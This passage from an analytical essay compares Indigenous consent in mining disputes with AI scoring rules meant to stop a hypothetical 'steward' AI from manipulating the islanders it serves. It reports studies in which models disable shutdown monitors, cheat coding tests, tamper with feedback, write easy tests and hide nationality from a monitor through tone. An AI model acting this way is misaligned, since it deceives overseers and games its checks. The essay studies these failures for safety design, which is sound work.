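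In April 2013 the Supreme Court sent the question to the village councils, which could consider cultural and religious claims to the land as well as individual ones. Amnesty International's *India* (2013) reports that the councils had to meet "completely uninfluenced" by the companies or by the central or state government. According to Down To Earth's *Gram sabha to be consulted on Vedanta's mining project, says SC*, a judicial officer had to be present, and the ministry would still make the final decision. The councils refused the mine. Down To Earth's *Niyamgiri* (2023) later called the case a textbook example of consent used well.

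The safeguards may be only part of the explanation. The Ngäbe-Buglé also kept saying no at their own congresses, with no judge present. People who have a firm view and a place to express it can apparently resist a great deal of courting. But the court's order did make it harder for anyone to replace the villages' answer with a more convenient one, as happened on the Pirá Paraná.

The order would be hard to copy on the island. A court can tell a mining company to stay away from a meeting, but the steward would have spent the previous year teaching the voters' children and answering everyone's questions, so excluding it for an afternoon would remove little of its influence.

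### The companies' side

Companies have reasons to want real consent. *'Free prior and informed consent', social complexity and the mining industry* (Owen and Kemp, 2014) identifies risk management as a key reason mining firms adopt consent policies. A clear agreement on how to share benefits and handle complaints makes trouble less likely. IIED's *Making consent work for quality investment in the extractive industries* similarly points out that conflict causes costly delays and damages reputations.

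This is the corporate version of the argument that good service is the cheapest way to win approval. The delay in Juchitán and the lawsuit in Colombia suggest that doubtful consent can be expensive. But the argument depends on people being able to make trouble for the company. Owen and Kemp warn that where people risk reprisals, a consent process can endanger them, and that its risks to them may exceed the risks to the business.

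Some agreements do seem to work. In *Free Prior Informed Consent (FPIC) in the mining sector*, a study for a German federal agency, Bornschlegl, Ocampo and Urrutia (2021) examined four Canadian cases, including the Voisey's Bay project's dealings with the Innu and Inuit of Labrador. They chose approaches that came close to international standards and had proved workable in practice. They also repeat a former UN special rapporteur's warning against assuming that the interests of Indigenous peoples and extractive companies always conflict.

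A community can also propose the project itself. The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta plans a 650-megawatt data centre and holds a 51% stake in it, Grist reports. Its leaders may still have to persuade their own members, but they will share in the losses if the project goes badly. A company that sells its credits and leaves might not share in those losses, and the steward wouldn't either.

The mining industry's standards have become stricter, at least on paper. *Free, prior and informed consent* (MacInnes, Colchester and Whitmore, 2017) traces the changes from the viewpoint of the Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for Indigenous rights. The main international mining council once asked its members only for "broad community support". In 2013 it told them to work towards consent but did not openly recognise a right to refuse.

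The World Bank's private lending arm also used broad community support as a standard, but dropped it after a review showed that it was almost impossible to establish with any certainty whether a project had such support. MacInnes and colleagues describe meetings that a subsidiary of the mining company Goldcorp held with Mayan communities in Guatemala in 2003. The company presented the meetings as consultation about a mine, but MacInnes and colleagues believe it used them to prepare for buying land.

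### The cases nobody records

We can't tell from these cases how often companies manipulate communities. Fair agreements that everyone keeps rarely lead to lawsuits, investigative reporting or doctoral research, so the published record probably makes companies look worse than they are. The four Canadian cases have the opposite bias, because the researchers chose them for their success.

A second gap in the record is more worrying for the island. Manipulation that succeeds completely also leaves no dispute, because people who have come to love a project do not sue over it. In all the contested cases here, someone noticed and objected, and outsiders could examine evidence such as dated minutes, a contract and a shareholder statement that did not match the company's own study. The record is therefore more useful for detecting improper signatures than gradual changes in what people want.

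### Wanting the mine and wanting the yes

A mining company wants ore, and consent is one way to get it. The steward's reward is the consent itself. To see what follows, let V be the value of a mine to the company, and let q be the chance that the community later withdraws its permission or blocks the work. Once the company has its permission, further influence is worth

V × (the amount by which influence reduces q).

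If nobody can take the permission back, q is zero, so the company gains nothing more by courting people and may even neglect them. The steward always has something to gain from courting people, because its reward depends on the next rating, however secure its position is.

Few companies are that secure, so the contrast is one of degree. The coal industry in West Virginia kept campaigning long after its mines had opened because public opposition could still threaten its political power. International standards also say that consent should be ongoing. This protects communities, but it raises q and so gives a company more reason to keep influencing them. A mining company whose permit faced a yearly vote would behave more like the steward.

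The steward is safer than a company in some ways. A company cannot move a copper deposit, so it has to win approval for roughly the mine it planned. If the islanders dislike the archive, the steward can offer evening classes instead and lose nothing. It also has no reason to ignore complaints after the islanders agree. And it has no private security force, whereas Indigenous people on the Isthmus of Tehuantepec have reported killings of people defending their land against wind farms, according to Ramirez.

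The steward could influence people more easily than a company can, though. A company must pay for every meeting, clinic and advertisement, and it gives up if the expense grows too large. The steward talks to the islanders anyway, so slanting what it tells them would take almost no extra effort. Its interest would also be harder to see. Villagers in the Niyamgiri hills knew that the companies wanted bauxite and could judge what they heard accordingly, whereas the islanders would be listening to a teacher whose only apparent aim was to please them.

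## Scoring the agent by preferences it has not influenced

The steward's campaign raises its reward because the islanders' later ratings count towards that reward. A designer could instead score the steward by preferences it has had no chance to change, so that campaigning would not raise its reward. Choosing which preferences to use is difficult, because the options are preferences the islanders held years ago and hypothetical ones that nobody has ever held.

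### Keeping the first survey

The simplest choice is pre-influence preferences. The designer surveys the islanders before switching the steward on and uses their answers to score everything it does afterwards. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, the steward maximises the expected value of

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + … + R_θ₀(step H−1),

where θ₀ is the preference state at the start. Over three years, campaigning and then running the archive earns 10 + 20 + 20 = 50, against 180 for teaching, and a longer horizon only widens the gap. Flattery stops paying too, because the score ignores any fondness for the steward that develops later.

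Now suppose the islanders would have changed their minds anyway. More of them find work on the mainland, where they can listen to recordings but cannot attend a class. Left alone, they would give these ratings:

| Year | Teaching | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 |

In the third year the steward still scores 60 for teaching and 20 for the archive, so it keeps teaching people who would rather have recordings. This is lock-in, and it happened without the steward manipulating anyone.

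The steward may still try to change the families' minds before long. If the classes need pupils and families drift away, it can raise its score by persuading them to return. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. If the designer first surveys Bob after his conversion, the AI's best policy is to keep him converted, and to convert him again if he recovers.

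Repeating the survey every five years would reduce the lock-in but bring back the incentive to campaign. A steward that plans beyond the next survey would campaign in the year before it. It would lose 50 points that year but gain 150 over the following five years, by scoring 90 a year instead of 60. Carroll and colleagues add that people who are already locked in may ask for more of the same. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models take part in a loop of this kind, in which they learn people's beliefs, reinforce them and then learn them again. Its simulations with language-model agents show how the loop could make a population's views less diverse.

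Scoring an agent by people's initial preferences can even reward it for changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If his initial preferences set the score, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though once he is a poet he would rate every step −10.

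The islanders might likewise give their highest rating to a village where everyone speaks only the old language, then come to resent the language after a year of living there. This is less clearly a failure, because people do make sacrifices for ambitions that bring them little happiness, and a community may want its language back even if life becomes less comfortable. But a steward scored this way would have no reason to stop when the islanders asked it to.

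### An adviser that lags behind

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when AI assistants hold people to their past values. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, give every simulated person an assistant and follow three quantities. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best under present social conditions. For one person and one assistant,

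change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V),

change in M = λ(V − M).

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its picture, w is how quickly the person learns from conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. Keeping the first survey for ever corresponds to λ = 0. If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up behind them by

(α + λ) / (λw) steps.

With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a person the assistant does not pull at all is 20 steps behind. The lag grows to 40 steps when α is 0.1 and 120 steps when α is 0.5. Faster updating shortens it: raising λ to 0.5 while α stays at 0.1 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24.

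The person has little chance of noticing, because the gap between them and the assistant's picture of them settles at 1/λ steps however strong the pull is. In the model, people rely on an assistant as long as its picture fits them, so they keep using it while both fall behind. After a simulated sudden change in conditions, a weakly anchored population soon recovered, but a strongly anchored one stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. The steward's approval rating could also look healthy in those circumstances.

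People also help to make the conditions they live under. When Tomašev and colleagues let social norms follow what people already value, the speed of change falls to

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)],

where v is the speed that outside forces alone would produce and κ is how quickly institutions follow people's values. If κ equals w, norms change at half of v without any pull from the assistants, and at a third of v when α equals λ. They call this "double stagnation". It could easily happen to a culture, since the islanders' views about who may tell a story help to decide who learns to tell it.

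As a remedy, they suggest weakening the pull when a person's values no longer fit conditions, and also updating the assistant's picture faster. This would require measuring E, which is a doubtful guide on the island because the values best suited to present conditions might be those of the mainland job market. A community that asks for help preserving its language is asking to slow its adjustment to those conditions. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary. Their model uses no data from real people. Its assistants only pull values towards the past, so it describes a steward tied to an old survey much better than one that pursues new ratings.

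### What the islanders would want by now

Counterfactual preferences avoid the simplest kind of lock-in. At each step t, the designer asks which preference states people might have reached if the agent had done nothing, and averages their scores:

Σ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) R_θ(step t),

where the sum runs over the preference states θ. Adding up the steps gives the total. With the drift in the island's ratings, the plans compare as follows.

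| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching throughout | 60 | 45 | 30 | 135 |
| Campaign, then archive | 10 | 45 | 70 | 125 |
| Teaching for two years, then archive | 60 | 45 | 70 | 175 |

The steward does best to follow the islanders' change of mind, and gains nothing by hurrying it along.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent cannot affect its goal if it is told to pursue what someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, but it can write its own goal if it is told to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. To prevent this, we can tell the agent to pursue what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but the note is not evidence of what someone else would have written.

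The same construction works for any way of learning a goal. The designer chooses a default policy d, works out which histories h would follow from it in each possible world μ, and adopts the goals that the agent would have learned from them:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | d, μ) P(R | h).

This makes the process uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues built the comparison agent in their career experiment this way. When neither parent's answer was known in advance, it earned 5.0 on average, about twice what the ordinary agent earned by the mother's standard. It took its goal from the mother because its default policy, going east three times, led to her, and a default of going west would have made the father the authority. A designer who chooses the island's default in the same way decides whether the elders' council or the youth assembly speaks for everyone. The island also poses a practical problem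 that the experiment did not, because the agent could ask the mother but nobody can ask the islanders as they would have been if they had never met the steward.

Counterfactual scoring also deprives the real islanders of their say. Suppose the classes go so well that by the third year people rate them 85 and the archive 25. Without the steward, they would have preferred the archive by 70 to 30. Because the steward is scored on that counterfactual preference, it closes the classes even though everyone enjoys them. Free, prior and informed consent requires the agreement of living people, so a high counterfactual score cannot count as consent, even if it is useful in training.

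The rule also works poorly where people's preferences would have developed badly without help. If the islanders would have gone on believing their language was worthless, the steward gains nothing by arguing honestly against that belief. The rule does not improve Derek's case either, because without the assistant he would still have wanted to become a poet.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which an agent may maximise current ratings only if people's preferences develop exactly as they would have if the agent had done nothing. This rules out influence, but it would also forbid any class that made a child fonder of the language. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing.

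### Rewarding only the work

Farquhar and colleagues propose keeping the path to the rating that runs through the steward's work and cutting the one that runs through the islanders' preferences. Their path-specific objective has the agent choose the action a that maximises

E[U(a, X_d)],

which is the expected total reward from a if the preference state X had developed as it would have under a default action d.

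They illustrate it with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. The agent earns 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, which it can use only if the person is out of the way, so an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so pushing has no calculated benefit and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path.

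An agent like this can respond to changes it did not try to cause. Each year the steward could start from the islanders' actual preferences and consider only how those would develop from then on. It would therefore keep the classes that everyone had come to enjoy. It would also accept and benefit from any shift that its own earlier work had caused by accident.

The path-specific objective does not reward some influence that counterfactual scoring would reward. Suppose the steward charms parents into sending more children, and the fuller classes turn out to be better. Islanders who had never met the steward might approve of the improvement, so counterfactual scoring would reward the charm. The path-specific objective would not, because the improvement depends on the steward's effect on the parents' minds. For the same reason, the steward would get no credit for much of what good teachers do,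 such as making a shy teenager want to speak. If the preference state includes beliefs, it would also get no credit for the effect of truthfully telling people that the last fluent elders were ill.

Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive is safe only if side effects are unlikely to be bad, an assumption they call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. Beliefs on the island may be less stable, because a single steward supplies much of the influence. The Indian writers' sentences drifted towards Western styles even though the AI they were responding to had no incentive to change their writing.

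Stability does not hold in their own test, which simulated recommenders serving ten types of user with ten types of article and assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

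The designer also has to calculate U(a, X_d), and beyond a single step no experiment can determine its value without further assumptions. The first year's classes affect later ratings directly, because children can now speak, and indirectly, because parents feel differently. The calculation requires a second year in which the children have had the classes but the parents feel as they would have without them. Researchers can't observe this combination, because any island they study either has had the classes or hasn't.

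Farquhar and colleagues therefore use simulations, where the designer can assume enough about the mechanism to fill the gap. They tried three methods: simulating preferences under a default policy, applying a rule of thumb about how preferences drift, and holding preferences fixed. All three reduced the drift by similar amounts, which is encouraging for anyone who has only a rough baseline. But the researchers wrote the simulated users themselves, and nobody has a comparable description of the islanders.

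### Putting a price on influence

A designer could also penalize the agent for influencing people's preferences, instead of removing that influence from its score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first trained a model on 7,500 ten-step histories of what users saw and chose. The model learned to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed, although the researchers had to assume how preferences lead to choices.

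They then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores for the same recommendations. These used the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if a recommender had picked items at random. The results for recommenders that planned ahead were:

| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
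| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drove users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also lowered the score from current preferences by about 30%. Some of the rise in the sum is unsurprising, because the penalised recommender had trained on it.

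A designer would rarely know fully how people's preferences change, so the more useful test is the one that relied on the learned model. A penalised recommender trained only on that model's predictions still reached a sum of 15.52 with the simulated users. The model correctly ranked it above a manipulative recommender trained the same way without the penalty, but it estimated the manipulative recommender's sum at 7.17, more than double the true sum of 3.36.

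The "natural" baseline is also questionable. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used people who could see all the content and fully control how their preferences changed. They used random recommendations as a practical substitute, but these influence people too, as the drift in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed.

Suppose the island's ratings would not have drifted by themselves, and let ν be the weight on each of the two extra scores. After a campaign, a year of the archive earns 90 + 40ν, while a year of teaching earns 60 + 120ν. Teaching is better at every horizon once ν reaches 3/8, so a moderate penalty is enough to stop the campaign.

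It would not stop the flattery. Suppose the steward's remarks add one point to current ratings, and islanders judging by their initial or natural preferences would be indifferent to them. The remarks raise the first score by one and leave the other two unchanged, so the steward is still rewarded for making them. The penalty applies to actions that islanders would rate badly by their initial or natural preferences, not to the change of mind itself.

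*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting the change directly, with a budget B:

Σ distance(expected preferences with the agent, expected preferences under a baseline policy) ≤ B,

where the sum runs over time, together with a limit on the change at each step. Flattery would now count against the steward, provided someone could measure its effect. But the steward would do best to spend its whole allowance where influence paid most, and in the vote on the archive it had to persuade only five people. If the designer applied the formula to the community's average, the steward could also make 50 islanders keener on the archive and the other 50 equally hostile to it without using any of the budget.

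The choice of baseline is also unsettled. The paper notes that an AI tutor might need to be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences encode harm, such as discrimination and addiction. Shame about one's own language after a century of official contempt may well be another example, but a designer who decided so would be judging the islanders' culture on their behalf.

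### A plan that every version of the islanders would accept

Carroll and colleagues' study of changing preferences also offers a rule that takes no position on which preferences are legitimate. A plan passes only if every preference state that people could reach would find it at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to preference state θ. They call such a plan unambiguously desirable. Among the plans that pass, the designer picks one that nobody could improve for one preference state without making it worse for another. The rule allows an agent to change people's minds, as long as they would welcome the plan both before and after the change.

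Suppose the islanders could be in any of three states: they feel as they do now, they have come to love the archive, or a clumsy campaign has left them disgusted with the steward.

| A year of | As they are now | Converted | Disgusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steward | 40 | 35 | 70 |
| Teaching | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Archive | 20 | 90 | 10 |

If only the first two states were possible, neither programme would pass on its own. The current islanders would prefer no steward to the archive, and the converted islanders would prefer no steward to the classes. But three years of teaching followed by one year of the archive would average 50 for the current islanders and 45 for the converted ones, which is better than inaction for both. The rule would push the steward towards a compromise, which is an attractive result.

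This no longer works once the steward could also cause disgust. Disgusted islanders prefer a year without the steward to anything it might do, so every plan that involves doing something fails. These preferences count because the steward could cause them, even if it never does. A steward with more power over people's minds could cause more such states of mind, so getting any plan approved would be harder. That may be reasonable caution, but it makes the rule hardest to use for the most capable systems.

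Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may permit only inaction, and suggest that people should then ask whether to build the system at all. They also found that every other rule they compared could produce plans that were worse than inaction according to some preference state. *Constructive Alignment* describes the rule as too conservative for practical use. This objection is strong for the island because doing nothing is not a neutral choice. The last fluent speakers will die whether or not the steward acts, and some islanders who would have wanted help may realise it only afterwards.

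### Finding a baseline after a generation

Most of these rules require someone to estimate what people would have wanted without the agent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that even inaction is hard to define in practice. On the island, inaction could mean that the elders teach without help, that the government pays for a different project, or that nobody does anything. After 25 years, many of the adults would have known the island only with the steward there, and a few might exist only because their parents met in its classes.

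Records from before the steward arrived are the most secure evidence, because it cannot have influenced them, but they become less useful with time. Suppose the archive's rating was 20 when the steward arrived and had been rising by about one point a year, but ordinary changes of mood leave the true trend uncertain by one point a year either way. The forecast for 25 years later then ranges from 20 to 70. Old surveys also don't cover choices that did not exist when researchers conducted them, and outsiders may have written the questions.

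A neighbouring island without a steward gives more recent evidence. Imagine that the archive's rating changes as follows over ten years:

| | Before | After ten years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island with the steward | 20 | 70 | +50 |
| Neighbouring island | 25 | 55 | +30 |

If both islands would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the steward accounts for 20 points, and without the steward its island would have given the archive 50. But with only two islands, a school closure on one could produce the same difference. Communities that accept a steward may also differ from those that refuse one, and their languages and histories always differ somewhat.

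A community that AI has not influenced might also be hard to find. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that language models increasingly shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. The neighbours might have no steward but still ask a commercial chatbot about their children's schooling. Comparing the islands would then show the difference between two kinds of AI influence. The paper notes that culturally diverse models and people's own distrust of algorithms could weaken the effect, so the problem may be worse in some places than in others.

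Introducing stewards in stages would deal with some of this. Suppose 12 islands agree to take part, and each year three of them, drawn by lot, receive a steward. The islands still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started, and because the order is random, the keenest communities are no more likely to go first. But the last three islands get their stewards in the fourth year, which leaves no islands for comparison, so the design could measure effects over the first three years well enough but not over a generation. Measuring effects over a generation would require some islands to wait 25 years while their last fluent speakers died. The estimates would also be averages over several islands, whereas the scoring rule requires an estimate of what this particular community would have wanted.

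Switching the steward off for a while might let short-lived effects fade. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal focus. In the large persuasion trials, more than half of a conversation's effect faded within a month. A pause could not bring back elders who had died, and it would do much less to reverse beliefs that islanders had since passed on to their children.

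The steward could try to manipulate even a good baseline. If its score depends on the neighbouring island's ratings, the steward gains by influencing the neighbours too. If the score depends on old records, the steward gains by influencing how people interpret them, and on this island it runs the archive. The designer would need to keep the surveys where the steward could not reach them and have someone else make the estimates.

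A rough baseline can still expose a crude campaign, but it could miss a gradual one. If the archive's rating jumped from 20 to 90 in a year while the neighbours' ratings hardly moved, the islanders would have good reason to ask what the steward had been telling people. If the steward's small remarks in lessons raised the rating by an extra half a point a year, they would add about 12 points over 25 years, and the rating could still be well within the range the old surveys predicted.

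## Changing what consent pays and how it is asked for

All the scoring rules so far change whose approval counts, and most need an estimate of what the islanders would have wanted without the steward. A designer who distrusts such estimates could instead change how much the steward is rewarded for approval, or how the islanders give it.

### Consent as a condition

The simplest change is to make the islanders' wishes a limit on the steward's work, as Convention 169 does. The designer could reward the steward for running a good archive, judged by some measure other than approval, and let it open the archive only if the islanders agree.

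The steward would still have a reason to campaign. Suppose a running archive is worth 10 to it, a refusal is worth nothing, and the chance of a yes is 0.4. A campaign would raise that chance to 0.7 but subtract 1 from the value of either outcome. The steward's expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4 without the campaign and 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 with it, so it gains 2 by campaigning.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot with the same problem. At the door of a concert, the robot is meant to give wristbands to people it judges to be adults, and it later earns a reward of 1 for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. Staff check only 1% of the guests whose ID the robot has not checked, and penalise its mistakes. The robot earns most by giving everyone a wristband, averaging 0.99 per guest, about twice what it would earn by giving them only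 to guests who look old enough. The wristband rule is meant to keep alcohol away from teenagers, but it also gives the robot a reason to hand out wristbands.

Making consent a condition helps a little, because once the islanders have agreed, the steward gains nothing by making its supporters like it more, unless the islanders can withdraw their consent later.

### Paying the same for a refusal

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to make the agent indifferent to the answer. When an event changes what the agent can earn, the designer adds a corrective reward:

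what the agent would have expected to earn without the change − what it now expects to earn.

If the islanders refuse, the steward's expected score is 0 instead of 10, so the designer adds 10 to its score. The steward now gets 10 without a campaign and 9 with one, whatever the islanders decide, so campaigning lowers its score by 1. A similar correction cancels what the robot stood to gain from extra wristbands, and it goes back to giving them only to people who look like adults.

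The credit has to be about the right size. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. They prove that the agent will give up some reward to keep people from pressing the button if the reward for shutting down is too small, and to make them press it if that reward is too large. They warn that in the second case the agent might do harm on purpose to get itself shut down.

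Let c be the steward's credit for a refusal. The campaign pays when

0.3 × (10 − c) > 1,

which means when c is below about 6.7. If the steward could also spend 1 to make a yes less likely by 0.3, perhaps by presenting the plan rudely, it would do so when c was above about 13.3. Any credit between those figures prevents both, so a rough estimate is good enough to stop an expensive campaign. Remarks during lessons are much cheaper. If a remark costs 0.01 and changes the chance of a yes by 0.02, the safe range shrinks to between 9.5 and 10.5.

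*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) develops a newer, related method for agents that might resist changes to their goals. The agent earns what it predicts each action would be worth if it could ignore any change, plus a small bonus for accepting changes. In one of Hudson's simulations, an agent picks fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers a change to its goal. Agents that earned a large reward for accepting the change often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went looking for supervised fruit. Agents using Hudson's method mostly did not do this.

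Hudson also tried the method on three language models, just by describing the goal in their instructions. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time on average. Hudson's version of the goal cut this to 1.0%, but it did not make the work more honest, as the models still cheated in about 92% of cases.

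Hudson also notes that indifference does not strictly discourage the agent from preventing a change in ways that don't reduce its reward, and advises designers to make sure that interference always reduces it at least slightly. Slanting a remark in a lesson may not reduce the steward's reward. An indifferent steward would then have no reason either to slant the remark or to avoid slanting it, and habits from earlier training could decide what it does.

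A more basic difficulty is that an agent rewarded only for consent has no goal left if a no earns the same reward as a yes. The designer then has to base the reward of 10 on something else, such as the number of children who speak the language or the quality of the recordings. The dangers of rewarding those measures made asking the community look attractive in the first place. Indifference makes the measures less dangerous, since the islanders can refuse a plan without the steward resisting, but it doesn't make them good measures.

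### What an indifferent steward neglects

Suppose the islanders refuse the archive because they have heard, wrongly, that a foreign company will sell the recordings. The steward could correct the mistake in five minutes. But it gets 10 whether they accept or refuse, so if correcting them has any downside for it, it does best to say nothing. The same is true if the islanders accept the archive because of a mistake. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists among the known weaknesses of indifference that the agent has no incentive to make sure people give it the right instruction.

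Strict neutrality could also suppress good advice. *Corrigibility* requires an agent not to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Likewise, a steward that discovers a serious fault in its archive should tell the islanders, even though this makes them more likely to refuse.

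An indifferent agent may also fail to prepare for refusal. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent that cannot affect whether an event happens, and earns a fixed amount whenever it happens, behaves as if the event were impossible. A steward with a fixed credit for refusal would similarly spend nothing on keeping the elders' classes ready in case the islanders chose them. Carey and Everitt describe a variant called causal indifference, which calculates the agent's reward as if someone outside its influence had set the instruction. This agent prepares for either answer, but it still has no reason to keep people informed.

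Making the steward indifferent to the answer also doesn't give it a reason to ask. Suppose a vote delays the archive and lowers the steward's reward by 2. The steward would get 8 after either answer, but 10 if it opened the archive without asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar point about shutdown buttons. If the compensation equals only what the agent would expect once it had reached the button, the agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button. The designer would have to score an unapproved archive at 0 and keep the steward from opening one unnoticed.

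Finally, the arrangement may not last. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its own corrective reward, though they suggest a small adjustment that would make the reward more stable.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Indifference suits a single yes-or-no decision. For the steward's daily conduct, the designer needs feedback on thousands of small actions, any of which might affect the people giving the feedback.

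Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose asking people about a different action from the one the agent has just taken. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, a, and asks for approval of the other, k. What it observes is

observed approval = genuine approval of k + distortion caused by a.

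Training then makes k more or less likely. The agent drew the two actions independently, so the distortion is the same on average for every k and cannot favour one action over another.

For instance, suppose the islanders would rate a class 60 and a day of flattery 40 if their mood didn't affect their ratings, but flattery cheers them up so much that they rate anything 30 points higher. With ordinary feedback, flattery scores 70 and the class scores 60. With decoupled feedback, a steward that flatters people half of the time gets average ratings of 75 when it asks about classes and 55 when it asks about flattery. Both ratings are 15 points too high, but the class still leads by the correct 20 points.

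Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent receives feedback as a score, represented by the distance between two blocks on the floor, so it can raise its score by moving a block.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
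| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement seems to have come from using approval of single steps, which gave the agent no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. A committee that watches for sudden jumps in the steward's ratings could miss gradual influence for the same reason.

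The approval in this experiment came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, so nobody could flatter it or change its values. The proof also assumes that the distortion affects every question equally, so it fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise approval of themselves in particular. Persuasion usually has this kind of selective effect. An argument for the archive makes people like the archive, and perhaps like being told about it, but not everything else.

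Decoupling still gives some protection in that case. Suppose islanders who have just heard the argument give the action of making it a 90, the rest give it a 10, and everyone gives a class a 60. With ordinary feedback, the steward asks only people who have just heard the argument, so the argument always scores 90. With decoupled feedback, if the steward makes the argument on a share p of days, the argument's average rating is 10 + 80p, which exceeds the class's 60 only when p is more than 5/8. Training would therefore discourage the argument in a steward that made it less often than that and reinforce it in one that made it more often. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee might still hold if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough.

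This calculation assumes the effect wears off overnight. If the islanders stay converted, they will approve of the argument whichever action the steward has just taken. Decoupling separates a judgement from the action that distorted it, but it doesn't help when that action has a lasting effect on the judges.

### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted judge

No planning horizon was safe for the steward, since a long one led it to campaign and a short one led it to show a misleading film. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way round this by having the agent look only one step ahead while someone else thinks about the future. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

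immediate reward + an overseer's present judgement of how much the action will help later.

Later rewards do not affect how training adjusts the present action. The overseer can think as long as necessary, or even commission research, but must not base the judgement on the action's actual outcome.

On the island, the campaign would score 10 because the islanders dislike it now, and the later ratings of 90 would not count. The film would score badly if the overseer foresaw how people would react when they learned it was misleading.

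Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the most relevant one, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor missed this. The MONA model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

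In the other settings, under ordinary training, a model learned to write easy tests for its own code, and an agent in a grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both. The model that writes easy tests resembles a steward that teaches the islanders to want whatever it finds easy to provide, and MONA removes the reward for that kind of preparation.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but find that it still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval of its current action, including by persuasion. They say that MONA cannot cure sycophancy, because a flattering answer takes only one step. Letting the agent explain its action to the overseer may make the problem worse.

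A single step can be enough to change which plan the islanders prefer. In the large persuasion trials, one conversation moved people roughly ten points, so a plan the islanders would rate 52 from a plain description could reach 62 after a good pitch and overtake the classes, which they rate 60. The designer could have someone else write the descriptions or divide the work into smaller steps, although a step can hardly be smaller than a remark to a lonely learner.

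The method also depends on good overseers, and 100 islanders cannot judge every action in advance. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained with a learned overseer never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, so the low rate may be due more to the training than to a general problem with learned overseers.

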